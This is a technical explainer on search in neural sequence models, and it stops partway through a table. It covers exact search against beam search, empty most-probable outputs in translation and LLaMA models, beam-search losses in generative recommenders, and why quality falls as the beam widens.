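The depth-first search skips everything that follows "a b", because no output that begins this way can have a probability above 0.1375 and "a end" already has 0.1925. Beam search of width 2 dropped "a end" only because of its rank. Pruning by a probability bound is safer than pruning by rank, but nobody can tell in advance how much work it will take. Beam search keeps at most k candidates at each step whatever their probabilities are, while the depth-first search must follow every branch that stays above the bound.

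In principle, the search may never finish. In the coin model of the previous section, for example, it would follow the run of heads forever. Stahlberg and Byrne report only that their method often finishes in practice. On their translation models, it finished without a time limit when they did not constrain the output length.

### Half the translations are empty

Stahlberg and Byrne used all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set from 2015. Their main model was a Transformer base, the smaller of the two standard transformer sizes at the time.

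| Search | Search errors | Empty outputs | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was the end token alone. The BLEU score of 2.1 and the length ratio of 0.06 under exact search are not quite consistent. At a ratio of 0.06, the brevity penalty would reduce BLEU to practically zero, and a score of 2.1 requires a ratio of at least 0.2. Most of the text is missing in either case.

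Widening the beam hardly helped. Beam search with width 100 took ten times as long as with width 10 and still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of the sentences.

About nine in ten of the search errors at width 10 were on sentences whose mode was empty. Beam search of that width never returned an empty output, so it made an error on every such sentence, and these account for 51.8 of the 57.7 percentage points. When the mode contained text, width 10 missed it for about 12% of sentences and greedy search for about 45%. The 57.7% error rate is therefore a poor measure of how well beam search finds good translations, since most of the outputs it missed were empty and so useless as translations.

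Other network designs gave similar results. The table also includes three systems that Stahlberg and colleagues built for a 2018 translation competition: a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network (SliceNet) and the larger standard transformer.

| Model | Empty modes | Search errors at width 10 | BLEU at width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| SliceNet | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
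| LSTM | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |
| Transformer base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |

The best of the four systems has the fewest empty modes, but better systems don't always have fewer. Transformer base scores 1.7 BLEU higher than the LSTM but has more empty modes. Even the best system gives the empty output the highest probability for a quarter of the sentences.

Long sentences fared worst. For almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens, the mode was empty.

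### Fixing the length

Even when empty outputs are forbidden, the most probable translation is often far too short. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the exact search but required every translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source sentence. Many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The models thus give too much probability to short translations in general, and the empty output is the extreme case.

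A length constraint makes exact search much slower. The search can no longer use the empty output's probability as a bound, and the remaining complete outputs have lower probabilities, so it can drop fewer branches. Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on a sentence if it took more than a day on one processor, so the run with a minimum length covers 73.0% of the test set. The runs in the next table cover 48.3%. These sentences are easier than average, since beam search with width 10 scores 37.0 BLEU on them and 30.3 on the full set.

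| Search | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam search, width 30 | 36.7 | 0.98 |
| Exact, no constraint | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the length of the width-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the length of the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam search, width 10, length-normalised | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam search, width 30, length-normalised | 36.3 | 1.04 |
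| Exact, length-normalised | 36.4 | 1.03 |

The unconstrained exact search loses almost ten BLEU points to a beam of width 10. Missing words explain the whole loss. At a length ratio of 0.74 the brevity penalty is about 0.70, and without it the score would be between 38 and 39, slightly above the beam's 37.0. The words that exact search did produce matched the reference about as often as the beam's words did. (This doesn't make the outputs good, since an empty output contributes no wrong words either.)

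When exact search is restricted to translations of the same length as beam search's output, it doesn't improve BLEU. Any search errors beam search makes among translations of that length are too small to affect the score. Problems arise when the model's probabilities are used to choose between translations of different lengths. When exact search is restricted to the length of the human reference instead, it gains 0.9 BLEU points. Real systems don't know that length in advance, but the gain suggests that choosing a better length would help more than improving the search.

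Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the length, which removes some of the disadvantage of long outputs. It also breaks the pruning rule, because an added token can now raise the score. Stahlberg and Byrne restored the rule by giving each length k its own bound:

γₖ = (k + 1) × log P(y_beam | x) / (|y_beam| + 1)

Here y_beam is the output of beam search and |y_beam| is its length. The bound is the log-probability at which an output of length k would match the beam's normalised score. If the beam found a translation of 9 tokens with a log-probability of −8, its normalised score is −0.8. To beat that score, a translation of 14 tokens needs a log-probability above −12, and a translation of 4 tokens needs one above −4. The search looks for the best output at each length up to a maximum, for example 1.2 times the source length, and then compares the normalised scores.

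Exact search with length normalisation reached 36.4 BLEU, 0.1 more than a beam of width 10 with the same scoring and 0.6 less than a beam of width 10 without it. Since exact search makes no search errors, the 0.6-point loss must come from the scoring. Stahlberg and Byrne take this as a sign that length normalisation produces translations of roughly the right length without repairing the model. That seems right, though 0.6 points on half a test set is a small difference, and the outputs were 3% too long, which may account for some of it.

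### Where exact search is easy

The amount of computation exact search needs on a trained model depends on the task. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* reports how many times the search had to run the network for four translation models and one grammar-correction model, all transformers of the same size. For about half of the translation sentences, 1,000 runs were enough to find the mode and confirm it, the same number that a beam of width 40 needs for an output of 25 tokens. Some sentences took around 100,000 runs, but none took a million.

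Search was far easier for grammar correction than for translation. Exact search needed fewer than 1,000 runs for nearly every sentence, and beam search always found the most probable output at widths above 10. On the translation models, a beam of width 500 still missed the most probable output for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair.

The likely reason is the greater variety of acceptable translations. The researchers measured this variety by comparing several human answers to the same input and counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. Among sentences of similar length, greedy search made more errors and exact search took longer on those with more varied human answers, but the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.19 for English–German). In grammar correction, the model gave its most probable output an average probability of 40%. By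 the 1/p bound, a beam of width 3 cannot discard a mode with that probability.

Word inflection comes even closer to having one right answer. The task is to produce a particular form of a word, such as the genitive plural of the German noun *Bruder*, one character at a time. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on models for 90 languages. The mode of their transformer was never empty. Greedy search missed it in fewer than 1% of cases, and a beam of width 10 always found it. For comparison, they tested a German–English translation model of the same general type, for which a beam of width 100 missed the mode on 44.3% of the sentences.

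In inflection, the empty output is far less probable than the mode. The mode's average log-probability was −0.617, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54, while the empty output's was −6.56, or about 0.0014. In a translation model, an empty output with the same probability of 0.0014 could be the mode, because no single translation of a long sentence has anywhere near half of the probability.

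A second model in the same study, a neural version of a hidden Markov model, did have empty modes. They made up 2.0% of the outputs overall, 8.7% in languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and 81% in Zarma, which had 56. Forster and colleagues therefore leave open whether empty modes come from tasks having many right answers or from too little training data for the difficulty of the task. Their results do rule out the idea that neural networks of this kind give the empty output too much probability whatever the task.

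### Empty modes in language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, took the depth-first search beyond translation. They ran it on five models, three of them with seven billion parameters:

| Model | Input | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, a translation model | Chinese news sentences to translate into English | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), fine-tuned on short stories | The first four sentences of a five-sentence story | 28.7% |
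| LLaMA-7B, without instruction training | Questions and instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca, LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions | The same | 16% |
| Guanaco, LLaMA-7B trained on conversations | The same | 7.7% |

Memory was the main obstacle with the larger models. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token. A simple depth-first search keeps a full copy of this store for each partial output on the current path, or about k²/2 entries at a depth of k tokens. Because the search often runs hundreds of tokens deep without branching, Yoshida and colleagues kept only the newest token's entry for each partial output and rebuilt the full store when the search returned to try a second continuation.

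The high figure for LLaMA-7B needs careful interpretation because the model was not trained on the instruction format used in the prompts. Alpaca and Guanaco were trained on examples that always contain a full response, which is consistent with their lower rates. Still, the empty output was LLaMA-7B's most probable output for seven prompts in ten, even though its probability was typically only 0.00011, or about one in 9,000 random samples.

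Whether the mode was empty also depended on the prompt's content. Most prompts for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, while the prompts that led to empty modes in Alpaca and Guanaco were mostly open-ended. Grammar correction and translation differ in the same way, but here the difference appears within a single model.

The LLaMA models also had bad modes that were not empty. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Guanaco's was often part of the prompt, and LLaMA-7B's often repeated the prompt, which a rule against short outputs would not prevent.

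### Why longer inputs have more empty modes

Like Stahlberg and Byrne, Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output is empty more often for longer inputs. Under the translation model, this happens even though the probability of the empty output falls as the source sentence gets longer.

The two trends are compatible because the best real translation loses probability much faster than the empty output as sentences get longer. In several of the published examples with long sentences, the empty output has a probability of about 0.0004. A 12-token translation is more probable than that if its tokens average at least 0.52 (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). With 30 tokens the average has to be 0.77, and with 60 tokens 0.88. Even if the empty output were ten times less probable for the longest sentence, the 60-token translation would still need an average of 0.84.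 The empty output's probability would have to fall exponentially with length, as the best translation's does, to keep it from becoming the mode, but Yoshida and colleagues found only a moderate decline.

A thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), states the condition exactly for a simple case. Take all strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and let all strings of the same length be equally probable. If the total probability of length ℓ is p(ℓ), each string of that length has

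p(ℓ) / 2^ℓ

because there are 2^ℓ of them. The empty string is the only one of length zero, so it keeps all of p(0). It is the mode unless p(ℓ) exceeds p(0) by a factor of 2^ℓ at some length. Suppose p(ℓ) grows by half with each letter up to length 10 and is zero after that. Ten is then the most common length, with a third of all the probability, and the empty string has only 0.6%. Yet it is still about 18 times as probable as any single string of ten letters.

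Yoshida and colleagues argue that a tiny share of faulty training examples would make even a perfectly trained model assign some probability to stopping immediately (see "Training experiments on the cause of short outputs"). They make an exception for the story model, which gave the empty ending a probability of four or five in ten thousand even though its training stories are clean. They count this as a model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

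### The best output of a given length

If a good translation ranks just below the empty output, the rest of the model's ranking may still be useful. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of each length up to 12 tokens. Searching for longer outputs took too much computation, for the same reason that Stahlberg and Byrne's constrained runs were slow.

One Chinese headline reports that bombs killed four people in a tourist area of Thailand. The model's most probable output is empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best output of four tokens is "Four people died", at −9.22. The best one of twelve tokens is "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60, so the empty output is only about five times as probable as a nearly complete translation. The twelve-token version is also more probable than the best outputs of six, eight or ten tokens. Adding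 tokens to a given beginning always lowers its probability, but a well-formed sentence can still be more probable than a shorter one that leaves something out.

The 1/p bound guarantees that a beam will find this headline's empty mode only if the beam is at least about 2,700 wide. People use much narrower beams, which helps explain why the problem went unnoticed for so long.

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that modes of a fixed length are nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the length leaves room for a full sentence. For the story model, all 30 modes in a random sample were grammatical and fitted the story. Their printed translations are also fluent, but some are wrong. One source sentence is about people discussing which chemicals to use to fix green pool water, but in the most probable twelve-token output, the speakers are turning the pool green. The reference translation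 has 32 tokens, so this example doesn't show what a mode of adequate length would look like. The automatic scores have the same limitation. On sentences with references of up to 20 tokens, BLEU rose from 0.3 at six tokens to 5.8 at twelve, which is still very low. The evidence for good modes at a fixed length is therefore strong for short outputs and mostly missing for long ones. Stahlberg and Byrne's run at the reference length scored 37.9 BLEU, which also supports the conclusion that such modes are good, though again on the easier half of a test set.

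### Guiding the beam towards a target length

For realistic lengths, Yoshida and colleagues fell back on beam search and added an estimate of how each hypothesis will turn out. Let a stand for the property they want, such as a total length of 30 tokens. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a partial output given that the finished one has this property is

log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + log P(a | x, y₁ … yₜ) − log P(a | x)

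The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The first is the ordinary beam score. For the middle term, they trained a small classifier that takes the model's internal state and a candidate next token and predicts how many tokens remain.

They compared this with a cruder method, which bans the end token until the target length and then forces it. With the target set to the reference length and a beam width of 5, the guided search found the more probable translation for 62.5% of the Chinese sentences and the crude method for 26.4%. The rest were ties. The crude method often reached the target length in the middle of a sentence, because its score doesn't depend on how many tokens are left.

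The more probable outputs also scored higher on BLEURT (63.9 against 59.9), a trained metric that compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference. BLEU showed no gain (17.3 against 17.4), perhaps because it penalises a cut-off sentence only lightly. The method takes its target length from the reference, so it is an experiment, not a usable translation system. At lengths that exact search can't handle, a more probable output of the right length was usually no worse and often better.

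For LLaMA-7B, the property was general quality, since length was only one of the model's problems. A separate reward model, which scores response quality, labelled the classifier's training examples, and empty responses always counted as bad. On 248 short prompts, human raters preferred the guided output in 55.0% of cases and the plain beam output in 30.5%. Guided search also received better reward model scores when plain beam search produced a non-empty response. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment is weaker evidence about the modes, because the classifier could improve the outputs by selecting for quality as well as by removing defective ones.

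### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are old. Stahlberg and Byrne tested systems from 2018 and 2019, and LLaMA-7B and its two variants date from the first half of 2023. Nobody appears to have published exact-search results for a general language model from 2025 or 2026.

Exact search may be harder on a better model. If training has made the empty output's probability negligible, it no longer gives a useful bound, and the search has to explore far more alternatives. The most probable output may still be bad even when the empty output is very improbable. A 500-token response with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so an extremely improbable output that stops early could still be more probable than the full response.

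The same pruning idea is still practical on newer models for some tasks with one right answer. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, used it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Their depth-first search keeps the bound fixed and collects every answer above it, instead of raising the bound each time it finds a better one. At a bound of 1%, there can be at most 100 such answers. The most probable answer was not always correct, so Franzen and colleagues rotated, reflected and recoloured each puzzle, multiplied each answer's probabilities across the versions, and chose the answer with the highest product. They solved 71.6% of the public evaluation puzzles, but did not report how often the most probable output was empty.

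For more general tasks, there is only approximate evidence. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following. They used beam search with widths of 1 to 3 and length normalisation, and also drew up to 32 samples and kept the most probable one. Neither method would be likely to find an empty mode. If the empty output came up once in 9,000 draws, as with LLaMA-7B, only about one in 280 sets of 32 samples would contain it.

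Zenn and Geiping compared answers to different questions in the same test and found that more probable answers were more often correct. Changing the settings of a search method almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Probability also did not consistently predict correctness among repeated answers to a single question.

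## Beam search checked against a complete ranking

Exact search over free text becomes very slow at realistic output lengths. Beam search is easier to check in recommender systems. Some of these work much like translation models. They read the list of products a user has bought and generate the next one token by token, using beam search to produce a ranked list of suggestions. Because a shop has a limited number of products, researchers can have the model score every one and compare the beam's list with the model's true ranking.

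### How the test works

Such a model writes either a product's title or a short code. The recommender TIGER uses codes, which a program makes by turning each product's description into a vector. The nearest entry in a fixed table becomes the first token, and further tokens encode the difference between the vector and that entry. Similar products therefore tend to share their first tokens. *History-Conditioned Joint-Prefix Alignment for Generative Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a TIGER-based system with 256 possible tokens at each position.

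During the search, a prefix tree of the catalogue blocks every token that doesn't lead to a real product, so the model can't return an empty output or an invented product. If all product codes have the same length, a preference for short outputs can't affect the result.

Ranking every product by its final probability is too slow for a working shop but practical in an experiment. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Generation to Item Ranking*, timed it against beam search on LC-Rec, a recommender they built on a four-billion-parameter language model. Scoring all 9,922 products in a catalogue of musical instruments took 5.05 seconds per user, while beam search of width 50 took 0.68 seconds.

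### Losses at the first token

*Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (Yao and Zhu, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison. Yao and Zhu trained TIGER on three Amazon product categories, with 11,924 to 18,357 products each, and tested both codes made with residual k-means and codes made with a neural method called RQ-VAE. For every test user, they counted how many of the model's ten most probable products the beam returned.

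| Category and coding method | Width 50 | Wider first step, same budget | Width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, k-means | 89.34% | 98.13% | 98.14% |
| Sports, k-means | 89.47% | 98.82% | 98.98% |
| Toys, k-means | 98.56% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Beauty, RQ-VAE | 94.66% | 99.50% | 99.50% |
| Sports, RQ-VAE | 88.39% | 99.29% | 99.29% |
| Toys, RQ-VAE | 99.03% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Whenever beam search lost one of the top ten products, the loss happened at the first token. Counting helps explain why. For a top-ten product to drop out of a beam of width 50, at least 50 other beginnings must be more probable than its own. At most nine of those can include a product that outranks it, so each of the other 41 or more must rank higher because it combines the probabilities of several less probable products. This can easily happen at the first token, because 256 possible tokens shared among 12,000 products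 gives an average of 47 products per token. It is much less likely at the second, because there are 65,536 possible pairs of tokens and most pairs in use cover only a few products.

Yao and Zhu therefore moved some of the beam's width from the later steps to the first. They measured the search budget by the number of partial codes the search may extend, including the empty one. Each code has four tokens, so a beam of width 50 extends the empty code and then up to 50 partial codes at each of the next three steps, for a maximum of 151. Widths of 100, 30 and 20 give the same total. This schedule recovered between 0.96 and 10.90 percentage points more of the exact top ten than a uniform width of 50. They chose it on the Beauty data, and it also worked on Sports and Toys without further adjustment.

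A control experiment on the Sports data with RQ-VAE codes confirmed that it matters which step is widened. When the search kept only 30 beginnings at the first step, it recovered 74.92% of the top ten, whether it kept 100 at the second step or the third. Widening the search after the first step could not bring back products that the first step had discarded.

For all 77,373 test users with RQ-VAE codes, the reallocated search used about half the budget of a uniform beam of width 100 and returned the same ten products in the same order. It saved only about 6% of the running time, because the network still had to run four times in sequence and those runs took most of the time.

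Beam search was less likely to miss products near the top of the ranking. On the Sports data, the wider first step gained 6.48 points for the top five products and 10.90 for the top ten. In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study systems that find documents by generating their identifiers, and prove that this kind of gap can occur even with a perfect model. For some distributions with a few relevant documents and a long tail of others, beam search always finds the best document but misses many of the others in the top k, because it ranks each partial identifier by the total probability of all the documents whose identifiers start with it.

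### A better search, nearly the same predictions

A list can match the model's ranking and still be a poor prediction of what the user will buy. Yao and Zhu tested the suggestions against each user's last product, which they had withheld from the model. On the Sports data with RQ-VAE codes, beam search of width 50 included that product in its ten suggestions for 659 of 35,598 users. The wider first step raised this to 677 and recovered 99.29% of the exact top ten, so a perfect search could have added little. For about 98% of users, the suggestions missed the product because the model ranked it too low, which translation researchers call a model error.

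Search errors reduced accuracy more on LC-Rec, though still not by much. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with NDCG@10, which gives 1 point if the user's next product is first on the list, 0.63 if it is second, 0.29 if it is tenth and 0 if it is missing.

| Search on LC-Rec | Overlap with exact top ten | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Width 50 | 90.28% | 0.0802 |
| Width 100 | 94.76% | 0.0816 |
| Complete ranking | 100% | 0.0842 |

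The complete ranking was 5% better than a beam of width 50. Zhao and colleagues trained a different model to score whole products instead of writing codes. It reached 0.0868 and took 0.07 seconds per user.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, found a similar pattern when they added a second recommender to TIGER. On office products, using it only to protect promising beginnings from being pruned changed NDCG@10 from 0.0949 to 0.0950, while using it only to reorder the finished list raised the score to 0.1035. Keeping a product in the beam is of little use if the model then ranks it near the bottom. Protection alone raised the score from 0.0983 to 0.1015 on LIGER, which already has another component for ranking the generated products.

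### Much larger losses with titles

Yang and colleagues, who gave the "Bocchi" example, also measured how often beam search loses a probable title. They fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters to write product titles and searched with a beam width of 10. When the user's actual next product was among the model's ten most probable titles, beam search pruned it in 88.28% of cases on a catalogue of books and 84.39% on toys.

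By contrast, the TIGER beam recovered about 99% of the exact top ten. Catalogue size can't explain the difference, because the two toy catalogues are almost the same size (11,758 and 11,924 products).

The narrower beam probably explains part of it. On the Sports data, TIGER's recovery fell from 99.29% to 74.92% when the first step kept 30 beginnings instead of 100, and it would presumably fall much further with a width of 10.

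Titles are also harder to search than codes. Two similar toys often share the first token of their codes, but their titles may begin with unrelated words. Titles can also have more tokens, which gives the search more chances to drop them. In more than 70% of the losses that Yang and colleagues examined, at least one token of the title was not among the ten most likely next tokens at its position.

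The studies also count different products, but this difference makes the gap wider. Yao and Zhu count all of the model's top ten, while Yang and colleagues count only the product the user chose, and only if the model ranks it in the top ten. On the Sports data, the near-exact search found 677 of the users' choices and a beam of width 50 found 659, a net loss of about 3%, while the loss across all top-ten products was almost 12%.

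A third way of counting losses is to follow every user's next product, whatever rank the model gives it. This gives high losses because it counts the model's errors along with the search's. Sun and colleagues did this with a beam of width 20 and found that only 6.69% to 13.84% of these products survived to the end of the code. On one of the Beauty models, Yao and Zhu found that a beam of width 50 dropped about half of the users' next products at the first token and another 37% at the second. The same beam kept 89.34% of the model's own top ten, so the model had ranked most of the dropped products low anyway.

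The figure of 88.28% also overstates how much accuracy beam search loses. Before any remedy, beam search found the user's next book in 2.28% of cases. If all of these hits had come from the 11.72% of top-ranked titles that it kept, a complete ranking would have found the next book in about 19.5% of cases, more than six times the best result for any method in the comparison. Many of the hits were probably books that the model ranked below tenth place, which made the list because beam search had dropped others above them.

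### Training a model to survive the beam

Standard training raises the probability of the whole correct title and takes no account of which tokens a beam would keep. Yang and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each token of the correct title:

log σ((log βₜ − log pₜ) / ξ)

Here pₜ is the probability of the correct token at position t, and βₜ is the probability of the token ranked B-th, where B is the beam width. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ξ controls how sharply it changes. The difference in brackets is positive if the correct token ranks below B-th, in which case the beam is certain to drop it. Training lowers this term by raising the correct token's probability relative to βₜ.

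Ruling out every possible loss requires running beam search on every training example, which made training take more than four times as long. The simpler version needs no extra runs of the network, because ordinary training already computes the probabilities of all next tokens.

Across four product categories, the method (BEAR) improved accuracy by an average of 12.50% over the best competing training method. The share of top-ranked correct products that the beam pruned fell by an average of 24.86%. If that average holds for the book catalogue, the beam still prunes about two thirds of the top-ranked correct titles. The extra term also makes the correct titles more probable overall, so reduced pruning doesn't account for all of the accuracy gain.

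Protecting only the first token does little to keep the products users choose in the beam. Sun and colleagues trained a model on beauty products to keep more of the right first tokens. The share of users' next products that survived the first step rose from 43.57% to 46.39%, but the share that survived to the end of the code hardly changed, from 10.07% to 10.10%. Training on the first two tokens together, using statistics on which products tend to follow one another, raised the latter share to 11.75%. NDCG@10 rose proportionally much more, from 0.0347 to 0.0477, so this training must have improved the model's ranking as well as survival in the beam.

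*APAO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another training method, which concentrates on whichever beginning of the correct code is currently weakest. In a live test on an industrial recommender, the method raised the predicted click-through rate by 0.9%.

### Short and long titles

Identifying products by their titles brings back the problem of length, which codes of equal length avoid. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted products into five groups by the number of tokens in their titles, so that each group accounted for a fifth of the products users chose in the test data. A recommender without a length bias should draw about a fifth of its suggestions from each group. With the usual sum of log-probabilities, beam search suggested far too many products with short titles. Products with short titles were not more popular in the training data, so popularity does not explain the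 preference.

Adding up log-probabilities doesn't in itself penalise long titles unfairly. If the model's probabilities matched users' choices, each product would have the right total probability whatever its title's length. The preference for short titles therefore suggests a model error, although pruning may also contribute.

The usual remedy, dividing the score by the number of tokens, made the recommender suggest too many products with long titles. On toys and office products, accuracy fell steadily as the correction became stronger. After the first few words of a long title, the catalogue's prefix tree often allows only one or two continuations, which the model predicts with near certainty. These tokens barely lower the title's probability but still increase the number by which its score is divided, so long titles rank too high.

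Li and colleagues replace the token count with a measure of how much choice there was. If the catalogue permits Vₖ tokens at position k, that position has a weight of log₂ Vₖ, and the length of the title is the sum of these weights:

U = Σₖ log₂ Vₖ

This is the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to pick out the title. The score is the weighted sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, divided by U. A forced token has a weight of log₂ 1 = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum.

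In the following invented example, two titles have equally probable first and second tokens, but one continues with four forced tokens, each with a model probability of 0.95.

| | Short title | Long title |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted next tokens | 1,024; 16 | 1,024; 16; 1; 1; 1; 1 |
| Token probabilities | 0.02; 0.20 | 0.02; 0.20; 0.95; 0.95; 0.95; 0.95 |
| Length U | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 14 |
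| Sum of log-probabilities | −5.52 | −5.73 |
| Sum divided by token count | −2.76 | −0.95 |
| Weighted score | −3.25 | −3.25 |

The sum slightly favours the short title, and dividing by the token count strongly favours the long one. The weighted score is equal for both, which is reasonable because both titles required the same real choices.

In the experiments, this score brought the shares of the five length groups closest to those in the test data. The full method also changes how the model processes the user's history, because products with long titles otherwise receive too much of its attention. The next table gives NDCG@5, the same accuracy measure for lists of five, for one of the study's two recommenders.

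| Version | Toys | Office products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.0123 | 0.0105 | 0.0062 |
| Attention change only | 0.0130 | 0.0124 | 0.0073 |
| New score only | 0.0192 | 0.0218 | 0.0093 |
| Both | 0.0195 | 0.0224 | 0.0098 |

The new score accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On its own, it raised accuracy by half on books and doubled it on office products. Across both recommenders, the full method scored 16.82% higher on average than the best competitor. These experiments used beams of width 10 and did not compare them with a complete ranking, so they can't show how much of the gain came from ranking finished titles better and how much from pruning fewer good ones.

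### What a catalogue cannot show about free text

Translation has no catalogue, so nobody can list all possible outputs and check which ones the beam missed. The prefix tree also removes the free choice of when to stop, which causes the most trouble in translation. A title can end only where some product's title ends, and a code always ends after the same number of tokens. These tests therefore provide no evidence on how often a model's most probable free text is empty or too short.

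The concentration of losses at the first token may not carry over either, since it depends on codes whose first token covers a large group of products, while a sentence can fall out of the beam at any point. Losing a sentence may also matter less in translation, because the system needs only one good output and can often express the same meaning in other words, whereas a recommender that drops a product has no other way to suggest it.

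Li and colleagues' length measure has no direct equivalent in free text. The whole vocabulary is available at every step, so all tokens would have the same weight and scoring would again amount to dividing by the number of tokens.

A finite catalogue makes it possible to prove that a list is correct without scoring every product. In *Beyond the Beam*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with the same kind of bound that Stahlberg and Byrne used for exact search: the log-probability of a discarded beginning is an upper limit for every product under it. After the beam search finishes, their program keeps scoring the most promising products, and it can stop once the lowest-ranked product on the list scores higher than every remaining limit. They add a second recommender's estimate to each score, but the argument also works for plain log-probabilities. The program never has to check more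 products than the catalogue contains, whereas in free text the number of possible continuations grows with every token.

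## What happens to quality and length as the beam widens

The most common test of beam search on free text is to run one trained model on the same inputs at several beam widths and score the outputs. In translation, quality usually improves over the first few widths and then declines. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) called this decline the "beam search curse" in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, and most later papers use that name.

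### What else changes with the width

The model stays the same throughout, so any change in the outputs must come from the search. A wider beam compares more hypotheses, but it also tends to change the length of the outputs and, in many programs, the point at which the search stops.

Even at a fixed beam width, changing when the search stops can change the scores noticeably. In the two libraries that Kasai and colleagues examined, the search stops once it has collected k complete hypotheses, where k is the beam width, so doubling the width also doubles the number required. They separated the two by adding a "patience factor" p, which makes the search stop after k × p complete hypotheses. With the width unchanged, doubling the number required raised the score for English–Polish translation from 52.1 to 53.0 on COMET, a trained quality metric. For news summaries, halving it raised ROUGE-L from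 34.4 to 35.4 on XSum and from 30.3 to 31.2 on CNN/DailyMail. Comparing widths in these libraries therefore mixes the effect of a broader search with that of a longer one, and the longer search seems to help translation and harm summarisation.

When to stop the search also depends on the scoring function. Under length normalisation, a partial hypothesis may still end up scoring higher than the best complete one. Yang, Huang and Ma continued the search until no partial hypothesis could do so, and gained about 0.9 BLEU at the same beam widths.

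### Shorter translations

Before neural networks, a wider beam usually meant a better translation. Phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from stored word sequences, commonly used widths of 100 to 500. According to Yang, Huang and Ma, Google's neural system used a width of 3 and Facebook's used 5.

Koehn and Knowles (2017) listed the decline in translation quality at large beam widths as one of six challenges for machine translation, according to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019). For the University of Edinburgh's systems in a 2016 competition, the best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Dividing scores by length improved the best result in five of eight translation directions and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in nearly all of them. Quality still fell at larger widths, mainly because the translations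 became shorter.

Yang, Huang and Ma measured the shortening on a Chinese–English recurrent network trained on two million sentence pairs. Both BLEU and the length ratio fell gradually as the width grew beyond 3. By width 5 the length ratio had fallen to 0.87, at which BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score by about 14%. Murray and Chiang (2018) also found that scores declined under another metric, METEOR.

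Yang, Huang and Ma explain the shortening in two steps. First, a wider beam finds end tokens sooner. In the middle of a sentence, the end token is rarely among the few most probable continuations, but a wide beam can keep improbable ones. As the beam widened, the average position of the first end token found moved steadily earlier. Second, shorter complete hypotheses tend to have higher log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with 242 complete hypotheses for a single sentence at width 80, so this part rests on one example, though it agrees with the results of exact search. Phrase-based models also gave short translations higher probabilities, but they could finish only after translating every word of the input, and they gave each output word a bonus.

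The best evidence that length was the main problem in this system is that wider beams helped again when Yang, Huang and Ma used scores that kept the length ratio near 1 (see "Changing the score or the goal of the search"). With one such score, average BLEU on the development set rose from 39.35 at widths 14 to 16 to 39.97 at widths 39 to 41. With simple length normalisation, BLEU also rose slightly over this range, from 37.73 to 38.15, although the translations were still 12% too short at the larger widths. A wider beam can therefore help even a system whose translations are too short at every width.

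The size of the decline varies a lot. On the transformer that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, widening the beam from 10 to 30 lowered BLEU by only 0.3, and the slightly shorter outputs are enough to explain that drop.

### An improbable token followed by easy ones

In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) offer an explanation that does not involve length. They studied translation, summarisation and image captioning. Wider beams returned more outputs in which a very improbable token near the beginning was followed by tokens that were quite probable given what came before. These outputs were more likely to get low quality scores than less probable outputs without this pattern.

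An invented example shows how widening the beam can lead the search to return such an output. Two outputs each have ten tokens, including the end token. Every token in the ordinary one has probability 0.6. In the other, the first token has probability 0.02, but the remaining nine each have probability 0.9.

| Tokens written | Ordinary output | Output with an improbable first token |
|---|---|---|
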